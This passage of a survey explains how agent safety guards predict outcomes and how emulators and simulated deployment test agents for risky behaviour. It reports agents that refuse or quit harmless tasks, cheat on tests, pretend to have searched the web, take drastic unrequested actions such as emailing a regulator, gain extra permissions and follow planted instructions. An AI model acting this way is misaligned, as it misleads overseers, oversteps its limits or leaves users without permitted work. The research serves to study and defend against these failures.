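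The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 148,000 examples. These combined records of how phone screens change with general safety data and invented descriptions of risky phone use. They tested it on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks, and summarised the results in weighted scores. One of these is the risk-cost score:

$$\text{RCS}_\alpha = \alpha \times \text{high-risk tasks completed} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{low-risk tasks refused}$$

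Both terms are shares, and a lower score is better. With $\alpha = 0.8$, SeerGuard cut the score from 0.301 to 0.145 for a GPT-5.1 agent. Yu and colleagues report the scores for several weights, so the underlying rates can be calculated. Each cell gives the rate without SeerGuard, followed by the rate with it.

| Agent model | High-risk completed | High-risk refused | Low-risk completed | Low-risk refused |
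|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 13% → 66% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 49% → 69% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 49% → 79% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the harmful completions, but the two stronger agents also lost about a quarter of their successful low-risk tasks. SeerGuard ends a task at the first alarm, so a single false alarm is enough to make a harmless task fail. The training data may also have contributed. In one invented example, the user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and the correct label for pressing the checkout button is "unsafe".

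Nearly all of the benefit came from checking actions. With the Qwen agent, the risk-cost score was 0.141 with the action check alone, 0.310 with the request check alone and 0.135 with both. An untrained Qwen3-VL model doing both checks scored 0.170. No version ran the action check without the prediction.

A separate test on 204 recorded phone runs provides indirect evidence that learning to predict screens is not enough to recognise danger. The base model had an F1 of 0.67 at detecting unsafe runs. A version trained only to predict screens scored 0.59, although it predicted them slightly more accurately than the base model did. SeerGuard's model, which also had the safety training, scored 0.72.

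The action check takes about 1.7 seconds and uses 3,400 tokens, which is acceptable for an agent that spends minutes on each task. Average task time fell slightly, from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes, because refused tasks end early.

#### A compact numerical state

DreamGuard predicts an action's outcome without generating text. A frozen language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network then predicts how the action would change a fixed-size summary, which the network updates after every step. Because the summary's size is fixed, the hundredth check takes about as much computation as the first. An average check takes 25 milliseconds.

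From the predicted summary, DreamGuard calculates two scores. The immediate score estimates whether this action would cause harm. The other, called prefix risk, estimates whether the run is heading toward harm within the next three steps. Lin and colleagues trained the second score with targets that shrink with distance. For an action $d$ steps before the first harmful one, the target is:

$$y = e^{-(d-1)/1.5} \quad \text{for } d = 1, 2, 3$$

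The targets are therefore 1, 0.51 and 0.26, and zero for anything earlier. DreamGuard averages the prefix risk over recent steps and combines it with the immediate score, so a high value in any of them raises the total. It blocks the action if the immediate score is above one threshold and holds it if the combined score is above another.

Lin and colleagues set each threshold so that only a chosen share of a group of safe runs ever scored above it. This controls false alarms as long as new safe runs resemble the ones in that group. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that provided the training data, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, another set of agent tasks, it caught 76.9% with a false-alarm rate of 29.4%. A company using DreamGuard would have to recalibrate the thresholds on its own traffic.

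Unlike SeerGuard, DreamGuard includes an ablation that removes only the prediction. The table shows results on ASSE-Security, a benchmark of threats such as data leaks and planted instructions.

| Version | Unsafe runs caught | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.2% | 9.8% | 0.83 |
| Scores the current state instead of the predicted one | 76.1% | 25.4% | 0.76 |
| No running summary of earlier steps | 100.0% | 73.7% | 0.75 |
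| No prefix-risk score | 83.4% | 24.9% | 0.81 |
| No immediate score | 37.5% | 7.1% | 0.52 |

Predicting outcomes hardly changed the number of unsafe runs caught, but it cut false alarms by more than half. These results may partly depend on where each version's thresholds happened to fall after calibration on a different benchmark.

In the live test, 35 of the 48 unsafe cases ended safely with DreamGuard, compared with 32 with TS-Guard, a step-by-step judge from Mou and colleagues' *ToolSafe* that makes no predictions. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with either guard. DreamGuard's advantage over a good judge was therefore small, although its low overhead would still matter for an agent that takes many actions.

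These numbers are of little use to a language-model judge because a score of 0.83 includes no details, such as invoices or backups, that the judge could compare with the rule. DreamGuard is better suited to screening every action to select which ones need a slower check.

#### A forecast trained for its usefulness

A forecast can be accurate about details that don't affect the verdict, so *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) rewards forecasts partly for helping the judge. It trains one 8-billion-parameter model, VANGUARD, both to forecast and to judge. VANGUARD first reads the run so far and writes a paragraph about what the agent will probably do next and what will result. It then reads the run again with that paragraph and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "potentially unsafe".

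During training, the model writes eight forecasts for each unfinished run and reaches eight verdicts from each forecast. The usefulness $u_k$ of forecast $k$ is the average reward of its verdicts, which depends mostly on whether the label was correct. The forecast's own reward is:

$$r_k = (1-\lambda)\,\text{Sim}(S_k, s) + \lambda\, u_k$$

$\text{Sim}(S_k, s)$ measures how well the forecast $S_k$ agrees with a summary $s$ of what actually happened, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Without the similarity term, the forecast would be rewarded only for usefulness and could become whatever wording produces the right label. The model is also told not to use evaluative words such as "harmful" in the forecast. At the verdict stage, it is told that the forecast may be wrong and should be checked against the record.

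The 75,180 training examples came from simulated runs labelled by GPT-5.5. Xiong and colleagues then used VANGUARD to guard a Qwen3-32B agent on four benchmarks. The table shows the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded or the agent behaved unsafely.

| Benchmark | No guard | Best other guard | VANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
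| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 32.3% | 7.5% |

Most of the advantage comes from LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents anticipate delayed consequences when planning. On AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in tool outputs, foresight made little difference.

These ablations are more informative than SafePred's. The failure rates are averages over three of the benchmarks, and the last column covers 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks.

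| Version | Failures | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full VANGUARD | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Trained without forecasting | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| No forecast when judging | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| True future supplied | 5.2% | 68.0% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for similarity | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for usefulness | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| The two jobs trained separately | 25.4% | 63.9% |

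Training with forecasts halved the failures and let the agent complete more harmless tasks. This is the best evidence among these systems that prediction itself can improve verdicts, though the forecasting version also had extra information in training, from summaries of real continuations. Replacing its forecasts with the true future lowered the failure rate by only another two percentage points, so most of the remaining failures had causes other than inaccurate forecasts. The blocking rule may be one of them, since the harness stops the agent only when the verdict is "unsafe" and lets "potentially unsafe" actions through.

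The results are sensitive to the balance between the two rewards. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.75 cut failures to 3.4% but also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 46.4%. Xiong and colleagues trained each version once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

#### The tools an agent could misuse next

An action can be harmless and still put the agent in a position to do damage. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, apply prediction to this problem. Their guard runs on a server that gives agents access to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It sorts predicted states into three kinds. In a safe state, no available action leads to catastrophe. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet but some action could cause a catastrophe. An unsafe state is a catastrophe or leads to one inevitably. Ideally, the server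 would offer only the actions in this set:

$$\Phi^*_t = \{a \in A : P(s_{t+1} \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s_t, a) = 0\}$$

The guard approximates this with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. When the agent calls a tool, the model predicts the result, classifies the new state and lists the tools that would be dangerous there. If the state is unsafe, the server blocks the call. Otherwise the call goes ahead, and the server leaves the dangerous tools out of the next tool list it offers. In one example, an agent creates a cryptocurrency account. The model predicts that the result will include a private key, so the server withholds the email tool for the next step. The agent can continue with other work, whereas SeerGuard would have to allow the action or end the task.

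Wang and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 112 tasks that tempt agents to gain extra permissions or resources. The instructions are deliberately bad, and some describe permission checks as faults to override. With a GPT-4o-mini agent, SafeMCP raised the share of runs that avoided the prohibited action from 37% to 92%, and the share that followed the expected safe procedure from 17% to 35%. On 144 ToolEmu tasks with a GPT-4o agent, the safety rate rose from 42% to 99%, while task completion fell from 25% to 22%.

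The main ablation skips the first training stage, which teaches the model to predict tool results and to identify dangerous later steps. On ToolEmu with GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the safety rate from 98% to 80% and completion from 15% to 12%. Because the stage teaches both skills, the drop can't be attributed to predicting tool results alone. No test separates the effect of withholding tools from that of blocking calls.

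The training runs used tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, two of the three test benchmarks, which may have made prediction easier on those two. On Agent-SafetyBench, which the model had not trained on, the average safety score still rose from 31% to 78%. The guard added about two cents to the cost of the ToolEmu test, but the total fell from $2.42 to $1.50 because the agent made 382 calls instead of 584.

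### How far ahead to predict

Predicting more steps ahead gives earlier warning, but reliability can fall quickly. If each predicted step has a 90% chance of being right and every step depends on the one before, a five-step forecast is right about 59% of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that errors can accumulate in this way and make an unsafe action look acceptable. None of the five systems predicts a long series of detailed states.

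| System | Detailed prediction | Longer view |
|---|---|---|
| SafePred | The next screen | A general description of the effect on the task |
| SeerGuard | The next screen | None |
| DreamGuard | The next numerical state | A risk score covering three more steps |
| VANGUARD | None | Three to six sentences about the rest of the run |
| SafeMCP | The result of the current call | Tools that would be dangerous at the next step |

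Xiong and colleagues measured how early a useful warning is possible by letting VANGUARD read only the first part of each run.

| Share of the run visible | AgentDojo failures | AgentLAB failures | LPS-Bench failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.1% | 20.0% | 49.8% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 17.3% | 27.9% |
| 75% | 6.2% | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| 100% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

Early forecasts were weakest on LPS-Bench, the benchmark about delayed consequences. With a quarter of the run visible, about half of the cases still ended badly, compared with 33.2% for Qwen3Guard, which makes no forecasts. Later steps supplied information that the model could not have predicted from the opening ones.

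When every action is checked, a later check can catch some of what an earlier forecast missed. In one SafeMCP run, the user wanted a door's access history sent to a property manager named Jason. When the agent searched the guest list, the model predicted that the results would show two clearly distinguishable Jasons. It labelled the next state safe and withheld nothing. The actual results contained several similar entries with ambiguous addresses. When the agent tried to email the history to one of them, the model classified the call as unsafe and the server blocked it.

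Predicting one step ahead is enough only if the harm requires another action from the agent. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. A judge can wait until the agent tries to create the link, provided its history shows where the file came from. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, an agent installs a new graphics driver to train a model, and the driver breaks an older program that needs the previous version. The damage requires no further action from the agent, so the check before the installation is the last one that can prevent it. That check has to predict far enough ahead to include the broken program, even if it predicts the steps in between only roughly.

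## Emulating the tools and environment to find risky behaviour

An emulator can reveal an agent's dangerous behaviour before the agent starts a real task, by simulating whole runs that put no real files at risk. A gate that predicts the outcome of one action at a time is useful only once the real task has begun.

### The emulator loop

An emulated test has five steps:

1. A designer, or a model, writes a user's request and chooses the agent's tools, with a description of what each one does. The designer also notes what the request leaves unsaid and which actions would be dangerous.
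2. The agent reads the request and the tool descriptions and writes a tool call, as it would in real use.
3. The harness sends the call to the emulator, along with the earlier calls and responses. The emulator writes what the tool might plausibly return. No command runs.
4. The agent reads the response and writes its next call. This continues until the agent gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.
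5. A judge reads the finished run and scores it.

For the file server, the designer would supply the employee's request and a shell, and note that the employee never said which files were safe to delete.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* sets out the scoring in the 2023 framework ToolEmu. In slightly adapted notation:

$$
\tau_N = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_N, o_N), \qquad s = J_s(u, \tau_N), \qquad q = J_h(u, \tau_N)
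$$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $o_n$ is the invented response to action $a_n$, and $\tau_N$ is the whole run. Judge $J_s$ scores safety and judge $J_h$ scores helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Without the helpfulness score, an agent that refused every task would look ideal.

In SafeAgent, Zhou and colleagues have the judge check each action before the emulator responds. If the action is safe, the emulator writes the result and the run continues. If it is unsafe, the run stops, and the system saves the request and the history as a risky scenario. The emulator therefore has to supply the circumstances that make an action unsafe, such as a folder listing full of invoices, but not the unsafe action's consequences. The average scenario took about a minute and $0.10 to produce.

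### Standard and adversarial emulators

A standard emulator returns what a tool would normally return. An adversarial emulator looks for conditions in which the agent could do harm. Zhou and colleagues use both, and their formulas differ by one input, apart from the prompts. In slightly adapted notation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Standard:} \quad o_t &= M_{\text{std}}(u, h_{t-1}, a_t) \\
\text{Adversarial:} \quad o_t &= M_{\text{adv}}(u, h_{t-1}, a_t, k)
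\end{aligned}
$$

The history $h_{t-1}$ contains the earlier actions and responses, and $k$ is a description of what could go wrong in this task.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to post the contents of a manuscript file on Twitter to share their joy. The agent first runs `cat manuscript.txt` to display the file. The standard emulator returns a cheerful sentence about small moments, which is harmless to post. The adversarial emulator returns a boast about receiving $10,000, followed by insults about a colleague who earns less. Posting that would reveal private information and offend someone, so a careful agent should stop and ask the user.

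The judge also receives $k$:

$$
v_t = J(u, h_{t-1}, a_t, k)
$$

This makes its job easier than that of a judge in live use, which has no list of dangers to look for. Zhou and colleagues report that the judge matched the majority label of three annotators 95% of the time. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as 0.51 between the judge and people and 0.63 between the annotators. Accuracy can be much higher than kappa when most cases have the same label.

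Zhou and colleagues define an unsafe action by the harm it causes, but warn against relying on a single simulated result. For example, an agent might run `sudo rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the computer, and the emulator might happen to deny permission. The judge should still call the action unsafe, because the agent had no reason to expect that response.

The SafeAgent scenarios were short, averaging 2.6 steps. The failures seem realistic enough for models to learn from, based on a small test. After training on safe responses to the invented scenarios, four open models safely handled 59% to 72% of 32 risky tasks that annotators had collected while using real systems, up from 28% to 47%.

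### What later papers report about ToolEmu

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToolEmu has 144 test cases that use 36 toolkits containing 311 tools. An emulated test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for a real sandbox. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be real-world risks.

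Li and colleagues call the other 31.2% a false positive rate, by which they mean the share of flags that people rejected, or one minus precision. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that the judge flags, can't be calculated without the number of harmless runs. Suppose the judge flags 100 runs and people reject 31 of them. Precision is about the 68.8% reported however many harmless runs the test included, but the false-alarm rate is 15.5% if there were 200 and 3.1% if there were 1,000.

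The figure also combines two kinds of error. The emulator may have produced something that could not happen, or the judge may have misjudged a plausible run. A better judge would fix only the second kind.

Later researchers have treated ToolEmu's flags as candidates to check. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, generated 934 runs with it, and a judge flagged 524 as risky. Removing near-duplicates left 468, and filtering by hand left 328. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the file server case, a user's disk is nearly full and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

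Tang and colleagues used the 328 runs to test nine models in three ways:

| Test | What the model receives | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short description of the situation and the action | Over 98% |
| Identification | The full run, with every call and response | 60% to 88% |
| Execution | The run up to just before the risky action, which it must continue | 5% to 26% |

A model can therefore recognise a risk in a summary but miss it in a long record. The summaries make the test easier, though, since phrases such as "without verifying their importance" hint at the answer. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The execution scores do not show how often agents fail in general, because the researchers built the test from runs in which agents had failed.

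Emulated tests are more reliable when they compare two versions of an agent on the same scenarios. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* used ToolEmu's adversarial emulator to test whether agents become safer when instructed to quit if they can't rule out harm. Across 12 models, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the tasks. All 144 cases are built around a possible danger, so the study can't show how much these instructions would reduce useful work in ordinary use.

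### Whether realism changes the measured rate

If agents behave differently in an invented environment than in a real one, the test may mismeasure their safety. Li and colleagues examined 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour and concluded that more realistic environments produce higher rates of unsafe behaviour. Their main example is OpenAgentSafety, where agents with real tools in containers behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of cases, compared with 23.9% in ToolEmu.

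The comparison can't isolate the effect of realism. The ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent tested, while the OpenAgentSafety range covers only tasks classed as safety-vulnerable. The agents, tasks and judges also differed. ToolEmu's adversarial emulator should, if anything, raise its rate.

Li and colleagues' own taxonomy explains why such comparisons are difficult. They sort benchmarks along six axes:

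- where the pressure to misbehave comes from
- how realistic the environment is
- what the agent is able to do
- how the benchmark decides that something was unsafe
- whether it scores single actions, outcomes or longer patterns
- whether it also measures usefulness

Two benchmarks usually differ on several of these. Li and colleagues also compared how four benchmarks ranked 12 models and found almost no agreement (0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). GPT-5.4 was among the safest models on AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests from users, but every planted instruction in AgentDojo succeeded against it. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo.

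Some of this disagreement is expected, because refusing a harmful user and ignoring a planted instruction are different skills. Ten of the 12 models also scored zero on a third benchmark, InjecAgent, so its scores are of little use for ranking them. These results are a good reason not to compare rates across benchmarks, but they provide no evidence about emulation because none of the four benchmarks uses an emulator.

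#### Making the same test more realistic

Experiments with Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, come closer to isolating realism. In a Petri audit, an auditor model plays the user and invents the tool responses, and a judge scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A common measure of realism is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model mistakes the audit for the real conversation. A rate of 50% would mean the model can't tell them apart.

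In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real tool definitions, codebases and standing instructions to copy. In the scenarios, an agent had to fix a program that could not pass its tests, and was told not to alter the tests. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

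Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, improved the auditor's messages and tool responses one turn at a time. The auditor wrote four candidates for each turn. A copy of the model under test criticised them, the auditor revised them twice, and the copy chose the version that looked most like real use.

| Model under test | Win rate before | Win rate after | Concerning behaviour |
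|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

These mixed results suggest that realism does not always raise the measured rate. The realistic audits were longer, more gradual and less openly harmful. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that arose within routine work. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the original audits had been drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. It did this when someone bluntly told it to drop the matter and it could not reach anyone else, a situation that never arose in the realistic audits.

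A more detailed simulated environment can also bring out more risky behaviour. *ANCHOR* (2026) lets its auditor create files and company applications for the agent to use. To keep hints of the planned harm out of the files, one model extracts only the user's job, industry and everyday tools, and another writes ordinary files from these details. With these additions, a combined harm score rose only from 82.1 to 85.9, but a measure of how far the agent went beyond its instructions rose from 29.6 to 55.2.

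### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Invented scenarios show what an agent might do, but not how often it will do it in deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for estimating this frequency. The method takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the last response from each and has a new model write another. Judges then measure how often the new responses show each kind of misbehaviour.

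This is harder with coding agents because one response can involve hundreds of tool calls. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. They started from about 120,000 runs by coding agents inside OpenAI, each with a complete record of the code at the time, and gave the simulator four aids.

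| Aid | How the simulator uses it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Repeats the real result of an identical call and adapts it for a similar one | Helps less if the new agent takes a different path |
| The code repository as it was at the time, in a container | Runs commands and returns their real output | Works only for commands that need no network or other outside state |
| A database of past tool calls and responses | Learns what a tool's output usually looks like | The facts come from other conversations |
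| Read-only access to network services | Looks up what a request would probably have returned | Can't carry out a change to see its effect |

Williams and colleagues tested the result with a discriminator, a model given the shared beginning of a run and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also helped by itself.

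This is a strong result for realism, but with the aids, some responses were outputs from a real copy of the code, so the method was partly a trial run. The result therefore does not show that a language model can convincingly invent a coding environment from nothing. The 11.6% result is a closer test of that.

The discriminator was also based on GPT-5.4, so it may have shared the simulator's blind spots. The real endings came from GPT-5.4, while the simulated ones came from GPT-5.5. If the discriminator rated GPT-5.5's work as more convincing, that could have hidden some flaws in the tool responses.

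It is more useful to check whether the agent misbehaves as often in the simulation as in real use. When Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic, most rates were close to the real ones. OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". Matching rates suggest that the simulation is realistic overall, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Calculator hacking is when the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a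 different pipeline for generating responses, which they have since fixed.

Deployment Simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in about 200,000 messages, so a company would still need an adversarial emulator to look for rarer failures.

### Why a realistic response can still be wrong

Realism tests favour typical outputs, even though harm often depends on something unusual. Suppose the agent on the file server lists the contents of `tmp_export_old`, which actually holds 4,212 invoices. The most believable response is a list of old export files, because the folder's name suggests them, and a discriminator would probably rate that list as more realistic than a list of the invoices. A judge that read the believable list would approve deleting the folder.

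Two findings from the Petri experiments suggest that a designer who selects only for realism could end up removing the dangerous cases. Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with one another and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful ones as tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that audits drifted away from their intended subject as they became more realistic. The drift was greatest with GPT-5.5, which kept the audit's purpose in view in only 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

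The consequences of an action are also harder to emulate than the immediate response. An emulator can imitate a successful `rm` perfectly by returning an empty line. But if it then fails to account for next month's accounting report needing the deleted invoices, the judge will never see the harm, even though every later response may look real. A discriminator that looks for odd output is unlikely to detect a missing event.

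To check simulated consequences, a designer has to run the same action in a real copy of the environment and compare the resulting states, as *EnvSimBench* does for single actions. This is practical for the small number of emulated runs that a judge flags. The designer can rebuild each run in a container, create the files the emulator invented, and see whether the agent repeats the action and what it changes. If the harm occurs again, that is evidence that the agent can cause it with working tools. Runs the judge passed also need spot checks, because the judge won't flag harm that the emulator left out.

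## Measuring simulation errors and what they do to a verdict

World models and emulators are both simulators, meaning they produce outcomes nobody has observed. Some differences between a simulated outcome and a real one affect the verdict far more than others. A forecast that gets the time of a deletion wrong by half a minute won't change the verdict, but one that omits invoices from the list of deleted files probably will.

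### Five kinds of error

The examples below are variations on the file server case.

| Error | Example | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Missed effect | The agent deletes `tmp_export_old`. The simulator shows 14 gigabytes of new free space and no sign of the invoices. | Missed harm |
| Invented harm | The agent deletes a folder of old installation files. The simulator lists customer contracts among them. | False alarm |
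| Wrong object changed | The agent deletes `tmp_export_old`, but the simulator removes `tmp_export`, which holds disposable files. | Missed harm |
| Earlier change forgotten | The agent deleted the only backup of the invoices ten steps ago, but the simulated backup catalogue still lists it. | Missed harm |
| Failed call shown as successful | The agent tries to copy the invoices to a backup drive that is full. The simulator returns a success message, and the agent deletes the originals. | Missed harm |

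The last three errors can also cause false alarms. If the agent had made a good backup but the simulator omitted it, the judge would wrongly flag a safe deletion. If file permissions would have blocked `rm` but the simulator showed the files disappearing, the judge would report damage that could not happen, though the flag would still be correct under rules that forbid attempts. The opposite error is also dangerous. If the simulator returns "permission denied" when `rm` would have succeeded, the judge doesn't see the deletion at all.

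Testing a simulator one step at a time cannot show whether it loses earlier changes. *GUI-CC* (2026), a benchmark for simulated phone interfaces, checks whether a simulator stays consistent with previous steps, whereas most older evaluations scored only the next screen.

### Single state changes

*EnvSimBench* removes the memory problem to study how well a simulator predicts a single change. Each of its 400 samples contains the recorded state of a small software environment, a tool call and the code that carries out the call. The simulator writes the tool's reply and lists the changes to the state. A program then applies those changes and compares the result with what the real code produced. A prediction counts as correct only if both the reply and the state match exactly.

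Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted the state correctly for 99–100% of calls that changed nothing, but for 10–23% of calls that changed something. Turning on the models' reasoning modes raised the second range only to 19–25%.

A larger set has 100 samples for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The last two columns show one of the better models.

| Changes to the state | State correct, all seven models | Gemini 3.1 Pro: reply correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro: state correct |
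|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 61% | 100% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 95% | 81% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 90% | 39% |
| 3 | 0–30% | 96% | 30% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 87% | 5% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 89% | 24% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 45% | 8% |

The partial recovery at seven changes occurs because the long lists that models got right in the original set were mostly repetitive, such as marking ten consecutive dates in a calendar as blocked. Deleting a folder is similarly repetitive, so a simulator that has the list of files might predict 4,212 deletions more easily than five different updates to a customer's order.

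When a call required five or more changes, many models listed none. They also tended to leave out new records, such as the log entry a tool creates when someone returns equipment. A safety judge relying on these lists would miss some of the call's effects, and the harm is often in the side effects.

Models also invented errors and data. One call added three valid wildlife observations to a database, and four models rejected it. DeepSeek-V3.2 treated the observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart, and the other three models treated valid latitudes as invalid. When another call requested an analysis of Toyota's shares, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a complete analysis of Sony's. It also did not mark a task as completed because it treated the task as already completed, although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

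For four of the seven models, between 60% and 100% of the wrong states with one to five changes came with a correct reply. A judge that reads only the simulated tool output would have no reason to suspect an error in the state, so a designer should also ask the simulator for the changed state and test the reply and the state separately.

These scores are stricter than a safety judge needs. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved a value that exists only once the code runs, such as a timestamp. Qwen3.5 found all five changes in one login example and still failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. The test is lenient in another way, because it supplies the state and the code. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a realistic state may be too large for one prompt, so the simulator's input can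 lack the evidence that decides the outcome, which on the file server is the contents of the folder.

Specialised training helped a little. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 6,230 examples predicted about 27% of the state-changing calls correctly, more than any of the large models, but it did no better than they did at five changes.

### Simulated tools compared with real ones

It is easier to predict whether a call succeeds at all, and Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real tools on this in *MCP-Persona*. They took 50 recorded calls to Lark, an office collaboration platform, half of which had failed. Before each test, they rebuilt the state the real call had started from, so that a missing user or calendar could not cause a failure.

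| Simulator | Real successes shown as successes | Real failures shown as failures | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the tools' documentation | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Based on recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

To build the better simulator, the researchers sent the real service a range of valid and deliberately invalid calls and recorded the results. A language model then wrote Python programs that reproduced the recorded behaviour. Documentation often omits a tool's limits and error messages, and the simulator that relied on it invented restrictions to fill the gaps, as the models did with the wildlife observations. That simulator also reported 8 of the 25 real failures as successes, an error that could make a judge believe a backup had been made when it had not.

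The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only 50 calls to one service, and agreement about whether a call succeeded doesn't show that the simulator gets every side effect right. The method is still attractive for tools an agent uses every day, because a company can build the program once from calls made in a test account instead of having a language model generate each response.

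### Predicting how serious an action is

An earlier measurement, *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), covers only how much an action matters, not the details of the new state. Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions from 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk according to their consequences. Searching a site is safe, adding an item to a cart is low-risk, and sending an email is high-risk.

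The leading models of the time averaged less than 60% accuracy and caught less than 60% of the high-risk actions, even though they were prompted to work out the likely outcome first. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was somewhat more accurate on average but caught fewer high-risk actions. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. The tuned model caught 90% of the high-risk actions on new websites in fields it had trained on, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which were absent from its training.

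Some errors came from relying on a label instead of predicting an action's effect. One model rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk because the label suggested a purchase, although clicking it did not necessarily place an order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that better world models of websites could fix such mistakes.

Newer guards score higher but have a similar weakness. In *OSGuard*, the best guard correctly sorted 79.9% of 324 computer actions into allowed, unrelated and unsafe. It did much worse on actions from tasks whose danger came from the current state of the computer, such as an existing file that a careless save would overwrite. When it guarded an agent through 45 tasks of this kind, the number completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15. OSGuard's labels and tasks differ from WebGuard's, so the gap between the two accuracy figures doesn't measure how much models improved.

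### Where text world models transfer

Training on records of an environment can produce a very accurate simulator if the environment follows a limited set of rules. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five text environments. The first two score columns below give the share of next states that a model predicted exactly. For the transfer ratio, an agent chose actions in the simulator and the researchers replayed them in the real environment. They then divided the resulting success rate by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment.

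| Environment | Best model without training | Trained Qwen2.5-7B | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (varied software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | Not measured |

TextWorld's transfer ratio is high despite its modest accuracy, because many differently worded descriptions are equally correct. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) similarly reports that agents working with screens gained more from knowing that a menu had opened than from seeing its icons accurately. For a safety judge too, the facts that the rules mention matter more than exact wording.

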